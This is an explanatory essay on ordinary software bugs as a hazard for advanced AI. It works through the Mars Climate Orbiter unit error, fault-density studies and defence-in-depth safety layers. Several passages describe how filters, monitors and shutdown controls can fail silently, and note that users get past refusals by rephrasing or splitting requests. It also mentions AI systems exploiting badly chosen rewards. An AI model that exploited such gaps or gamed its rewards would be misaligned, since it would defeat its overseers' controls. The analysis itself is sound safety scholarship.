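# Software bugs as a safety hazard for advanced AI

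## What software bugs are and why they matter for AI safety

A software bug is a defect in a program, its configuration or the interface between two programs that can make a system behave in ways its makers did not intend. Most bugs cause minor problems, such as a web page that loads badly or a form that rejects a valid address, but a few have killed people or cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems consist partly of ordinary software, and some computer scientists argue that ordinary bugs make them hazardous, separately from the better-known worry that an AI system might pursue goals its makers never wanted. The argument applies most strongly to the controls that developers put around an AI system, such as filters, monitors and shutdown commands, because a bug could disable one of them while the rest of the system kept working.

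### Faults, errors and failures

In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) set out the standard vocabulary of dependable computing, the branch of engineering concerned with when people can justifiably trust a computer system. In their vocabulary, a failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a wrong state inside the system, such as a wrong number in memory, that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error. Faults include worn-out hardware and operators' mistakes as well as bad code. A bug is a fault in code, configuration or an interface, and it can lie dormant for years until some input activates it.

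An invented example shows the chain. Suppose a chat service has a filter that should block dangerous messages, and the filter contains this function:

```
def should_block(message):
    return danger_score(message[:1000]) > 0.9
```

The function `danger_score` returns a number between 0 and 1, and the filter blocks anything above 0.9. The fault is the expression `[:1000]`, which cuts the message to its first 1,000 characters. A programmer added it to speed up a test and forgot to remove it. The fault stays dormant as long as users send short messages. Then someone sends 3,000 characters with the dangerous part at the end. The program computes a score of 0.1 instead of the 0.97 the whole message would get, and this wrong score is the error. The filter lets the message through, which is the failure. The fault is silent because the program doesn't crash or raise an alarm.

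If the long message had been harmless, the filter's decision would have been right even if the score was wrong. Many errors never cause a failure. Avižienis and colleagues explain that redundancy in the system, planned or accidental, may catch the error, or the program may overwrite the wrong value before using it. When an error does cause a failure, the chain can continue, because one component's failure is a fault for whatever depends on it. In *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, Laprie calls the step from fault to error activation, the step from error to failure propagation, and the step from one system's failure to the next system's fault causation. In the example, the filter fails and passes the message to the chat service, which has no other indication that the message is harmful.

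Random hardware failures need a different defence from bugs. Radiation might flip a bit in the memory that stores the 0.9, or a chip might wear out. Engineers guard against this by running the same calculation on several identical machines and comparing the results. This assumes that hardware parts fail independently, but identical copies of a program share every bug. If the same input always activates a bug, all the copies fail together, and Avižienis and colleagues conclude that protection then requires separately designed programs. Running the program again can help with what they call elusive faults, which depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests. They believe most of the faults left in large, complex software are elusive.

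A wrong requirement can cause the same harm without any bug in the code. If the written specification had told the programmer to check only the first 1,000 characters, the function would be correct and the specification would be at fault. Engineers therefore separate verification, which checks that software meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification is what the task needs. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) reproduces a list of computer risks by Peter Neumann that likewise has separate entries for mistakes in requirements, hardware flaws and program bugs. The distinction is not always clear, because people may recognise that a specification was wrong only after the damage is done, and may still disagree about whether what happened was a failure.

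### Code, weights and training

Code is a set of instructions that people (or, increasingly, AI tools) write and a computer carries out as written. Developers instead produce the central part of a modern AI system, the model, by training it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, describes an AI model as a network of simple processing nodes in layers. Each connection between nodes has a weight, a number that records its strength. In training, a program feeds the model billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights when the model gets something wrong, so nobody writes the weights or decides what any single one is for. This first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

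Developers then refine the model, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward function is the code or separate model that assigns the scores. It may imitate human judges' preferences, or it may check something definite, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Either way, the model learns to produce what scores well, even if a defect in the reward function makes the scores wrong. A flipped sign, for instance, can train a model towards the outputs its developers meant to discourage. Many recent models also write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. It improves their results on hard problems and gives an observer something to inspect. Monitorability is the degree to which that text lets the observer detect misbehaviour.

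An AI system combines one or more learned models with written software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Developers also add "scaffolding", software that lets a model make plans and use tools. Bugs occur in the written software, but they can also affect the learned models.

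Misalignment means that a model has learned a goal its makers did not want. It can happen even when the training code works as the programmer intended. Mind Matters (2020), a news site on natural and artificial intelligence, describes the often-repeated case of a vision system that was supposed to recognise tanks but learned to tell apart the backgrounds of the photographs. It also lists systems that exploited badly chosen rewards, including one that paused a game to avoid losing and one that rode a bicycle in circles around its target. According to the same article, however, most AI failures reported in the press turn out on closer examination to have other causes, including bugs in code.

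The dominant textbook in AI teaching, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, asks whether an AI system poses a bigger risk than traditional software, in a passage reproduced in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013). It looks at three sources of risk. The system may misjudge the state of the world, as when a missile defence system detects an attack that is not happening. Its makers may give it the wrong objective. Finally, its learning may lead it to develop unintended behaviour, which Russell and Norvig consider the most serious risk and unique to AI. An ordinary bug could also cause the missile error, so the list does not neatly separate old software problems from new AI ones.

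A bug is a defect in code, whereas misalignment is a condition of a trained model. A bug in a reward function can produce a misaligned model, but a model can also be misaligned without any bug, and a bug can disable the filter around a well-aligned model. An engineer can fix the filter by deleting the stray `[:1000]`. Fixing a bug in training code doesn't change the weights of a model that has already been trained, so the developer also has to retrain it, at least in part.

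It can also be hard to tell from a wrong answer alone whether the code or the learning produced it. Norvig (2016), in *Verification and Validation of AI Software*, described computer science as doing the right thing when one can define what that means, and AI as doing it "when you don't know what to do". When nobody can write down the right output in advance, there is no full specification to check the system against.

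### The safety mechanisms around a model

A safety mechanism is a system component designed to prevent, detect or limit harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* surveys the mechanisms that AI developers use. The main ones act either on the model during development or on the system while people use it.

| Mechanism | When it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Data curation | Before training | Removes harmful material so that the model does not learn dangerous capabilities |
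| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | In training | Rewards helpful and harmless answers |
| Adversarial training | In training | Teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones |
| Machine "unlearning" | In training | Suppresses particular dangerous knowledge |
| Content filters | In use | Block harmful inputs and outputs |
| User interaction monitors | In use | Look for malicious users, whom the developer can then shut out |
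| Internal computation monitors | In use | Look inside the network for signs of deception |
| Chain-of-thought monitors | In use | Read the model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour |
| Hardware-based monitors | In use | Verify that only authorised processes run on the chips |

Human oversight supplements these. None of the mechanisms is reliable alone. Users can get past a refusal by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps, and current methods for detecting deception inside a network are not robust. Developers therefore combine the mechanisms, a strategy called defence in depth. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, in which each slice has holes that the next one covers.

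The layers work as a defence only if their holes are in different places. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a paper on the safety of AI models that predict how their surroundings will change, warns that defence in depth requires more than duplication. The layers should rely on partly independent observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted component does not defeat them all. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one shared cause brings down several layers. If the chat service in the example used `should_block` to check both what users send and what the model answers, the forgotten cut would leave the same hole in both layers.

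Researchers in dependable computing have long recognised that protective mechanisms contain faults of their own. Avižienis and colleagues count such faults among the reasons why fault tolerance, the ability to keep working correctly despite faults, is never complete. They note that a mechanism for detecting failures can itself fail by raising a false alarm or by staying silent when something has failed. People notice false alarms, but a missed failure produces the same silence as a system that is working correctly.

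### Who has made the claim

*Rise of Concerns about AI* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015) is the best-known early statement of the claim. Thomas Dietterich was then president of the main American scientific society for AI, and Eric Horvitz directed Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond. At the time, prominent people, mostly from outside computer science, were warning that superintelligent machines might threaten humanity. Dietterich and Horvitz wanted researchers to keep investigating any way that people might lose control of AI, but they asked for more attention to five nearer risks, the first of which was bugs. The others were cyberattacks, machines that follow instructions too literally, awkward handovers of control between people and machines, and effects on jobs and wealth.

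They use "bugs" to mean programming errors in AI software, and they put literal obedience in a separate class named after the Sorcerer's Apprentice. In their example, a self-driving car asked to reach the airport as quickly as possible might drive at 125 miles an hour, which could happen even if its code had no errors. They cite autopilots and spacecraft as proof that careful testing and validation can achieve high quality. Machine learning makes that harder, in their view, because someone must guarantee the behaviour of a system that learned its task, even in situations nobody foresaw. They suggest that a second process could monitor the first and step in when its actions diverge from the designers' intentions. That process would normally be software too, so it could also have bugs. They add that a system in charge of weapons or financial markets, without careful oversight and failsafes,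 "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks".

In *When good A.I. goes bad* (2018), a column for INFORMS, the professional society of operations researchers, Joseph Byrum called a self-aware, malevolent AI unlikely and expected "far more mundane errors" to trouble advanced systems. He argued that AI is software running on hardware, that nobody can foresee every way either might fail, and that handing over more control leaves more room for error. One of his examples is Meltdown and Spectre, two security flaws that were present in the main chip makers' processors for more than a decade. Like software bugs, these flaws came from design rather than wear. Byrum blamed the growing complexity of chips. Intel's first processor, in 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and by 2018 the company packed 100 million into a square millimetre.

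Byrum's main example is the Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost in 1999 because of a mix-up of units. He also discusses the trading firm Knight Capital, where a technician accidentally let obsolete code go live in 2012. The program took on unwanted positions worth $6.6 billion, and the firm lost $460 million. Knight had no trading limits that would have stopped the orders or raised an alarm, and no policy of double-checking code before it went live. Byrum concludes that in both cases validation was the first thing people dropped under pressure, and that a simple test would have exposed Knight's flaw.

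Neither accident involved a machine learning model, so applying their lessons to advanced AI relies on analogy. Byrum gives no rates for mundane errors or malevolent machines, so his ranking of the two is a judgement. Dietterich and Horvitz cite spacecraft software as an example of good practice, while Byrum cites it as a warning. Both uses are fair, because the field has disciplined practices but they do not always prevent failures.

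### The argument in four premises

Put as an argument, the claim has four premises:

1. Large software keeps faults that nobody has detected.
2. A small fault can cause a large failure.
3. Advanced AI depends on large software that changes fast.
4. The mechanisms that keep advanced AI safe are partly software too.

If all four premises hold, an ordinary bug could disable the controls on an advanced AI system. The premises do not establish how likely this is, and each needs its own evidence.

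To show that large software keeps undetected faults, we need records of bugs found after release in programs their developers had tested seriously. Fault density, the number of faults per thousand lines of code, lets us compare programs of different sizes. Because these records include only the bugs people have found, we also need an estimate of how many remain, or at least examples of faults that went undetected for years in heavily used software.

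A single accident can show that a small fault can cause a large failure, provided investigators traced every link from the defect to the loss. A list of famous accidents cannot show how often this happens, because it leaves out errors that a second check caught or that the program overwrote before they caused harm. "Small" also needs a measure, such as the number of lines an engineer had to change, because without one, calling a fault small means only that it is embarrassing in hindsight.

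Judging how much advanced AI depends on large, fast-changing software requires knowing how large the programs that train and run the models are, how often developers change them, and how much of a system's behaviour comes from code. Learned weights might replace code that people would otherwise have written, in which case a more capable system need not contain more code. Outsiders can check little of this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that public knowledge of how developers build and safeguard their most advanced models is limited, especially for models that companies use only internally.

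Some safety mechanisms run as code, but showing that bugs threaten them also requires evidence that a bug can disable one without setting off an alarm, that this happens in AI systems as well as in older machines, and that the layers of protection share enough code or data for one bug to defeat several. The harm depends on what the mechanism was preventing. A broken filter may do no harm for months if the model is well-behaved and its users are honest, but if the model is misaligned or a user wants help with a weapon, the failure removes a protection that everyone believes is still there.

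## How a unit error destroyed the Mars Climate Orbiter

The Mars Climate Orbiter is Byrum's main example of a mundane error. It is a good test of the second premise because investigators traced almost every link between the code and the loss. NASA launched the orbiter on 11 December 1998 to study the Martian climate and relay radio signals for the Mars Polar Lander. On 23 September 1999 it fired its main engine to enter orbit, passed behind Mars and never made contact again. The spacecraft cost $125 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error*.

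The most detailed account of the accident is NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999). The board had less than a month to write it, because the Mars Polar Lander was due at Mars on 3 December and NASA wanted any relevant lessons before then. Its members included Peter Norvig, co-author of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, who then headed a computing division at NASA's Ames Research Center.

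### From the thrusters to the navigators

Lockheed Martin Astronautics, a contractor in Denver, built the orbiter and ran its day-to-day operations. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California managed the mission and navigated the spacecraft. The fault was in a program whose output Lockheed Martin passed to JPL.

The orbiter kept itself pointing the right way with reaction wheels, which are motor-driven flywheels. Sunlight pressing on the craft tended to turn it, and the wheels counteracted this by spinning faster. A wheel can only spin so fast, so the orbiter periodically slowed its wheels, firing small thrusters to hold itself steady. Each firing also pushed the craft slightly off its path, and the navigators had to account for all these pushes to know where it was going.

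After a thruster firing, the orbiter sent data about it to Earth, where a program called SM_FORCES (for "small forces") calculated the impulse, which is force multiplied by time, and wrote it to a file. The navigators used this file to model the trajectory. The file's interface specification required newton-seconds, but SM_FORCES wrote the impulse in pound-force seconds. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so every impulse in the file was too small by a factor of 4.45.

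Suppose a firing produced an impulse of 10 newton-seconds. The same impulse is 2.25 pound-force seconds, so the program would write 2.25, and the navigators would read this as 2.25 newton-seconds. The share of the push missing from their model would be

1 − 1/4.45 ≈ 0.78

or about 78%. The orbiter had a mass of 629 kilograms at launch, so an impulse of 10 newton-seconds would change its velocity by about 16 millimetres per second, of which the navigators would count less than 4. The missing 12 millimetres per second is slower than a garden snail can be hurried along, but over 100 days it adds up to more than 100 kilometres. The real firings varied, and the navigators kept adjusting their estimates to fit tracking data, so the actual error did not grow this simply. The example only gives a sense of scale.

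In the vocabulary of dependable computing, the missing conversion was the fault, the wrong trajectory in the navigators' computers was the error, and the loss of the spacecraft was the failure. The fault was silent because no program crashed and 2.25 looks as reasonable in a file as 10. It was also small, since multiplying by one constant would have corrected it. It was a verification problem rather than a validation problem, because the specification required the right units and the code did not follow it.

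### Why the error grew and was hard to see

The thrusters fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected. The navigators had assumed that the orbiter closely resembled Mars Global Surveyor, an earlier spacecraft with solar panels on both sides. The orbiter had a single panel on one side, so sunlight turned it much more strongly and the thrusters had to slow its wheels more often. The original plan was to flip the craft 180 degrees every day so that each day's turning would cancel the previous day's. Engineers later decided the flip was unnecessary and dropped it, but NASA's board found that nobody had told the navigators.

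Dropping the flip would probably have done little harm if the file had been correct, since the navigators would have had the right size for every extra firing. The orbiter might also have survived the unit error alone. It arrived about 170 kilometres too low. If that miss was roughly proportional to the number of firings, the expected number would have produced a miss of 12 to 17 kilometres, and the craft would have passed well above the dangerous part of the atmosphere. By this crude calculation, a reasonable engineering decision made a fault in someone else's program at least ten times more damaging, so blaming the loss on the unit error alone is slightly too simple.

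Tracking from Earth should have provided a check on the file. Navigators measure a spacecraft's speed from the Doppler shift, the change in the frequency of its radio signal as it moves towards or away from the receiver. This directly measures only motion along the line between the spacecraft and Earth. Most of the thrust in these firings was at right angles to that line, so it barely affected the signal. Most of it was also at right angles to the orbiter's direction of travel, so it pushed the orbiter sideways, towards Mars.

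The error was hard to detect, but the navigation data showed signs of it. The navigators calculated the trajectory separately from Doppler measurements, from distance measurements and from both together. The Doppler-only calculations consistently put the orbiter closer to Mars than the others did. People working on the mission worried about this disagreement through the spring and summer of 1999 but did not resolve it.

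The three solutions were also not fully independent, because all relied on Earth stations tracking a single spacecraft. In its second report, NASA (2000), the board called this a considerable risk, since small unobserved pushes could accumulate over a long flight. The Polar Lander's planners had included an alternative that also tracked a spacecraft already orbiting Mars, but this method was not in operation when the Climate Orbiter arrived.

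### The chances to catch it

The first chance to catch the error was before launch. An end-to-end test could have run a known thruster firing through SM_FORCES and the navigation software, then compared the resulting trajectory with the correct one. The board found no sign that anyone had run such a test, and could not establish whether anyone had independently verified the ground software. Because the error affected every firing, one case worked out by hand would have exposed it. Testing is much less effective against faults that appear only under rare conditions.

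The second report gives some reasons for the omission. The project had never classed SM_FORCES as mission-critical, so it did not get the review that critical software received. Some of its developers were new, inexperienced and inadequately trained. The Mars programme had also accepted large cuts in money and staff under a NASA policy called "Faster, Better, Cheaper". This partly supports Byrum's claim that validation is the first thing people drop under pressure, although the board blamed a lack of discipline more than the cuts.

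After launch, more obvious bugs hid the unit error for four months. The files from SM_FORCES had the wrong format and incorrect information about the spacecraft's orientation, so the navigators could not use them. The contractor emailed the navigators when a firing was taking place, and they estimated its effect themselves. Engineers finished repairing the files in April 1999. Within a week of starting to use them, the navigators could see that the numbers were too low to account for the changes in the orbiter's path.

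The navigators had noticed the symptom of the fault more than five months before the orbiter reached Mars. JPL's formal report for such problems, the "Incident, Surprise, Anomaly" report, would have kept the question open until someone answered it, but nobody filed one. The navigators relied on email, and some people on the mission did not know what the formal reports were for. NASA's board considered this lack of discipline in reporting and following up problems a critical deficiency.

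The orbiter itself correctly calculated the velocity change from each firing, in metric units, and routinely sent the results to Earth. The navigators did not know this until long after launch. According to the board, comparing the spacecraft's figures with the tracking data early in the flight might have exposed the unit error.

The mission therefore had several chances to catch the mistake, but they were not independent. Most of those after launch depended on the same small navigation team, which had joined shortly before launch, had taken no part in testing the ground software and had attended neither of the main design reviews. The team's organisation was running three Mars missions at once, and only the team leader and one navigator handled the orbiter in the period before arrival. If those two misunderstood the spacecraft, several checks weakened at once. This resembles a common-cause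 failure, except that the shared cause was a shortage of people and information rather than shared code.

### The last week

On 8 September the navigators calculated the fourth and last planned correction to the orbiter's course, which the craft carried out a week later. The correction was supposed to bring the orbiter to 226 kilometres above Mars at its closest point after the engine burn. Estimates of that altitude then fell.

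| When | Lowest altitude | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | 226 km | Plan for the fourth correction |
| 15 to 23 September | 150 to 170 km | Navigators' estimates during the final week |
| About an hour before the engine burn | As low as 110 km | Estimate using tracking data from the final day |
| After the loss | 57 km | Reconstruction with the thruster data corrected |

Engineers considered 80 kilometres the lowest altitude the orbiter could survive. No estimate before the loss was below that limit, so the team could always believe that the craft would survive. The estimates improved in the last day because Mars's gravity had begun to bend the orbiter's path strongly, by an amount that depended on how close the craft was, but the final estimate was still 53 kilometres too high.

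The orbiter's engine started on schedule. About four minutes later, the radio signal disappeared as the craft went behind Mars, 49 seconds earlier than the navigators had predicted. The signal should have returned after 21 minutes but never did. Nobody knows exactly what happened next. The board concluded that the orbiter had either been destroyed in the atmosphere or passed through it and gone back into orbit around the Sun. This final step is inferred from the orbiter's reconstructed altitude.

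A fifth course correction could have raised the orbiter's path shortly before arrival. The mission had a contingency plan for one, and the team discussed using it, but nobody had finished the analysis, tests or procedures, and there were no agreed criteria for when to use it. The command sequence for entering orbit was already on board and left no time to send a new manoeuvre, carry it out and check the result. A change of orbit might also have delayed the orbiter's work as a relay for the Polar Lander. After the accident, NASA planned to use Mars Global Surveyor as the relay instead, which suggests that the schedule was less binding than it had seemed.

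This decision looks worse in hindsight because the true altitude was 57 kilometres. The team's best estimate left 30 kilometres to spare, and an untested manoeuvre in the last hours might itself have lost the craft. But that estimate had fallen by more than 100 kilometres in about two weeks, and the team did not know why. Their method was missing something large, so they could not safely rely on the 30-kilometre margin.

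### What people get wrong about the accident

The error was in a program on Earth, which wrongly recorded the effect of the orbiter's thrusters. The spacecraft's engine and thrusters worked as planned, and so did its onboard software, which used metric units throughout. By contrast, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up in 1996 after its own guidance software failed in flight. Many retellings put the orbiter's error on the spacecraft. *Two NASA failures*, a University of Washington course slide, says for example that confused units made an engine fire too strongly.

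Even a later NASA case study, *Lost In Translation* (2009), wrongly states that SM_FORCES increased its figures by a factor of 4.45. The numbers in the file were too small, so the real push was larger than the navigators believed. It is easy to confuse the two by accident, and the popular version may come partly from the same mistake.

Engineers had treated the orbiter as the critical system and SM_FORCES, where the error was located, as supporting software, but the orbiter's safety depended on SM_FORCES. An AI developer could make the same mistake by reviewing a model carefully but giving little attention to a script that prepares its training data or converts its test results.

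### Whether the error or the missed detection was to blame

NASA's board named one root cause, the failure to use metric units in the ground software. But a week after the accident, NASA's head of space science, Edward Weiler, had said that people sometimes make errors and that "the problem here was not the error" (JPL, *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, 1999). He blamed NASA's systems engineering and its checks and balances for failing to detect the error.

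Much of the disagreement comes from how NASA defined a root cause. Its draft rules for investigations defined it as the first action or omission in the chain of events that an organisation could have controlled through its procedures or through individuals following them. A mistake always comes before the failure to detect it, so under this definition the mistake will normally be the root cause if better procedures could have prevented it. The board listed the missing tests, poor communication and unused fifth correction among eight "contributing causes". The label reflects where they came in the sequence and is very weak evidence of how much they mattered.

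The orbiter was lost because of both the unit error and the failure to catch it. It would have arrived near its planned altitude if the file had used the right units, or if one effective check had led someone to correct them. Responsibility is a separate question from cause, and Lockheed accepted responsibility for the unit error, as the Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that December.

Weiler's view is more useful for preventing the next accident. An organisation can make unit errors rarer through training and better tools, but it cannot expect its programmers never to make a mistake. The board also accepted that mistakes occur on spacecraft projects, and said that other projects usually have processes to catch them in time. A project that responded only to the root cause would check its units but remain exposed to other trivial mistakes.

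According to NASA's case study, the team patched the Mars Polar Lander's navigation software after the orbiter was lost, and the lander reached Mars on the correct trajectory. It then crashed because of unrelated software problems in its landing sequence.

### What carries over to AI

The orbiter's failure establishes the second premise of the argument about bugs, at least for spacecraft. A fault that one multiplication would have corrected led to the loss of an expensive and carefully built machine. The failure also shows that such a fault can get past reviews, tests and months of observation by capable people, even when they have seen evidence of it.

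Some of the conditions that allowed this are common in software, including AI software. One team's program reads numbers that another team's program wrote, and nothing in the numbers shows what they mean. A reward function with a flipped sign is a similar fault to a file in the wrong units. Its scores may lie in the usual range, and the training program will use them without raising an error. The comparison makes it plausible that such faults could go unnoticed in AI development, but only examples from AI development can show that they do.

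We also cannot infer from the accident how often small faults cause large failures. NASA's board noted that JPL had navigated spacecraft between planets well for 30 years. Because of that record, many people on the mission believed that "Orbiting Mars is routine", and the board thought this belief had made people less careful. But the record is also evidence that the usual checks catch most navigation errors, or that most of the errors they miss are harmless.

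NASA also had an independent team review six recent missions, according to its *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000). Three of the six had failed, one of them because of the unit error. Six missions are too few to give a reliable rate, and NASA began the review because several had just failed.

### Whether people can repair a fault after release

Developers can usually patch software after release. A chat service normally runs on servers its developer controls, so an engineer can fix a bug in its filter for every user at once. A spacecraft on its way to Mars seems to be the opposite case, so one might think the orbiter has little to teach about AI.

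The orbiter's fault was in a program on Earth, and engineers could have corrected it on any day of the nine-month flight, but nobody had diagnosed it. The navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies on 27 September, four days after the loss, and the unit error was discovered on 29 September. Being able to patch a program doesn't help while everyone believes it is working, as they usually do when a fault is silent.

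Fixing a bug also does not undo what it has already done. If someone had corrected the file in the final hour, the navigators would have known the orbiter's true altitude, but they would still have needed a manoeuvre to raise it. Similarly, an AI developer who fixes a training bug still has to retrain the model. If the developer has already published the model's weights, they cannot withdraw the copies that other people have downloaded.

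Sometimes a software repair introduces a bug that prevents further repairs. Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* gives the example of Viking 1, a lander that worked on Mars for six years. Its designers had made it possible to update its software by radio. In November 1982, engineers sent an update to help with its ageing battery and accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could no longer receive commands, so they could not send a correction.

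Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned about human extinction, and Nate Soares use the orbiter as an example in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They compare controlling superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds people at almost every mental task, with launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on Earth, but they cannot reproduce every condition of the flight. Similarly, they argue, researchers can test methods of control only on AI systems too weak to kill everyone. The methods must then work "on the first try" on a system that could, because nobody would survive a failure to try again.

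The comparison has a limit. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee sympathetic to the book, notes in *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a space agency can try again with a few more years' work and hundreds of millions of dollars. After NASA's failures in 1999, engineers corrected the Polar Lander's landing fault on a successor that might fly in 2003 or later, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Panel Faults NASA’s Mars Missions*. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence is the harder problem because an extinct civilisation cannot build a corrected version.

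Critics question how much depends on that first attempt. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the book's central thesis unproven, partly because the thesis depends on what happens before anyone builds a superhuman system. One reader of Yudkowsky's post replied that the real disagreement is over how much of what researchers learn from weaker systems will still hold for stronger ones. Yudkowsky accepts that earlier experience helps, and says that NASA's earlier probes helped too. He thinks the change in conditions will be much greater than the change from a test chamber to space, but his engineering examples cannot be used to measure it.

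Developers might gain extra attempts by detecting a dangerous system early and switching it off. Adler replies that the detection and shutdown would then have to work the first time, though he says he is torn because such measures seem like they should add some safety. They could add a lot if developers can test them thoroughly on weaker systems and if the measures fail independently of one another. A bug in the shutdown command would resemble Viking's antenna fault, because it would remove the means of correcting any other fault.

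The Mars Climate Orbiter only partly supports the argument about first attempts. Yudkowsky's other Mars example, the Mars Observer, supports it better. NASA lost contact with the Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best explanation is that fuel vapours had leaked past a valve and built up over 11 months in space, which a test on Earth would not have reproduced. The Climate Orbiter, by contrast, failed for a reason that a routine test could have found, and its navigators saw the symptoms for months. Better discipline would probably have saved it. This is encouraging for AI developers who can test for a fault before it does irreversible harm, provided they run the test and investigate results that look wrong.

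## Whether larger AI software contains more bugs

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter to a fault in one small supporting program. An advanced AI system depends on many such programs, so one might expect more bugs as AI systems grow. This could mean that a larger system has more faults in total, that it has more faults per thousand lines of code, or that its faults do more harm, and any of these can be true without the others.

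### Total faults, fault density and harm

The total follows from a simple formula:

expected faults = fault density × size

A program of a million lines with 0.5 faults per thousand lines has 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 expected faults. If its developers halve the density to 0.25 while the program grows to four million lines, it has 0.25 × 4,000 = 1,000 expected faults, twice as many as before despite the lower density. To keep the total at 500, the developers would have had to cut the density to 0.125.

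The formula is true by definition, so only evidence can show whether density changes as a program grows. A larger program has more faults if density stays the same or rises, and fewer only if density falls faster than the program grows.

The danger also depends on how often each fault causes a failure and how much harm the failure does. A thousand faults that each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure in a given year would together cause about one failure in a thousand years, while a single fault in a login page might cause one every day. *What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics*, a summary of research by the computer scientist Norman Fenton and others, cites a 1984 finding by Adams that a small proportion of latent faults causes most failures in operation. Developers could therefore remove most of a program's faults and barely change how often it fails, if they missed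 those few.

### How interactions grow

Some faults arise from the way programs interact, like the mismatch of units between the Mars Climate Orbiter's thruster file and its navigation software. A system with n components has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of components, so 10 components make 45 pairs and 100 components make 4,950, or 110 times as many. If every pair were equally likely to contain a mismatch, larger systems would have more faults per line of code.

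Most pairs of components in a real system never exchange data, however, because engineers design each component to exchange data with only a few others. If each component exchanges data with six others, a system of 100 components has 300 connections and a system of 1,000 has 3,000, so the number of connections grows only as fast as the number of components.

Components can also affect each other without exchanging data, by competing for the same memory or by changing something in the physical world. For example, dropping the orbiter's daily flip made the unit error more damaging. A problem may appear only when three or more components interact, and 100 components make 161,700 groups of three. There are too many combinations to test them all, but their number does not predict how many contain a bug.

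### Fault counts from telephone exchanges

In 2000, Norman Fenton and Niclas Ohlsson published one of the best-known tests of whether size predicts faults. They studied 140 modules, or self-contained parts of a program, from one release of a telephone switching system and 246 from the next. Most modules had between 1,000 and 3,000 lines. Fenton and Ohlsson compared the length of each module with the faults found in it during testing and operation.

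*What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics* found that the number of lines in a module predicted its number of faults reasonably well but its fault density very poorly. Faults were also concentrated, with the worst 20% of modules in the first release having 60% of the faults found before release but only 30% of the code.

Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić (2013), in *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems*, repeated the study on five releases of a mobile telephone switching product with more than 18,000 recorded faults. They found that a module's size only weakly predicted even its total number of faults, with correlations from 0.06 to 0.37, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation between size and the density of faults found before release was slightly negative in all five releases, from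 −0.19 to −0.10.

The negative figures do not show that writing larger modules makes code better. Density is faults divided by size, and this alone tends to produce a negative relationship between density and size. The study also included only modules with at least one reported fault, which left out the best small modules. A 500-line module needed a density of at least 2 faults per thousand lines to be included, while a 20,000-line module needed only 0.05.

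Recorded bug density also depends on how hard people look for bugs. In Fenton and Ohlsson's two releases, 93% and 77% of the faults found before release were in modules that had no faults afterwards. They suggested that a high density before release was more likely to indicate thorough testing than bad code. Galinac Grbac and colleagues, like an earlier replication, found instead that modules with many faults before release tended to have many afterwards. FORRT's *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system*, a record of attempts to repeat the study, lists the 2013 replication as mixed. A count of known bugs is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much testing produced it, and an AI developer that reports more bugs than its rivals may have worse code or better testers.

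All these comparisons are between modules of the same product. They show that long modules do not reliably have more bugs per line than short ones, but bugs per line could still increase as the whole product grows.

### The Linux kernel over time

The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, offers a more direct test because researchers can inspect every version. In *Faults in Linux 2.6*, Palix, Thomas and colleagues (2014) examined the versions released between December 2003 and July 2011. They used a program to search for a dozen kinds of fault, such as using memory after freeing it or failing to release a lock, which stops two parts of the kernel from changing the same data at once. The search produced 5,169 distinct reports, and the researchers judged by hand that 3,146 were real faults.

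Their method followed a 2001 study by Chou and colleagues, which covered the kernel's earlier growth. The two periods had very different results:

| Versions | Code size | Faults of the kinds checked | Faults per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 2.4.1 (1994 to 2001) | More than 17 times larger | More than 33 times as many | Roughly doubled |
| 2.6.0 to 3.0 (2003 to 2011) | 160% larger | 12.5% more | 57% lower |

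Fault density rose as the kernel grew in the early period, as someone worried about interactions might predict, but fell by more than half in the later period. The total number of faults still increased, from 751 to about 845, because the code grew slightly faster than the density fell. Palix and colleagues found that developers added faults at an increasing rate throughout the later period but, in many versions, removed them slightly faster than they added them.

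Part of the improvement probably came from efforts to make drivers, the code that operates particular pieces of hardware, more reliable. Many researchers took up this work after Chou and colleagues found that drivers had certain faults at up to seven times the rate of the rest of the kernel. By about 2006, the overall fault rate in drivers had fallen to the kernel's average, and some other parts had higher rates.

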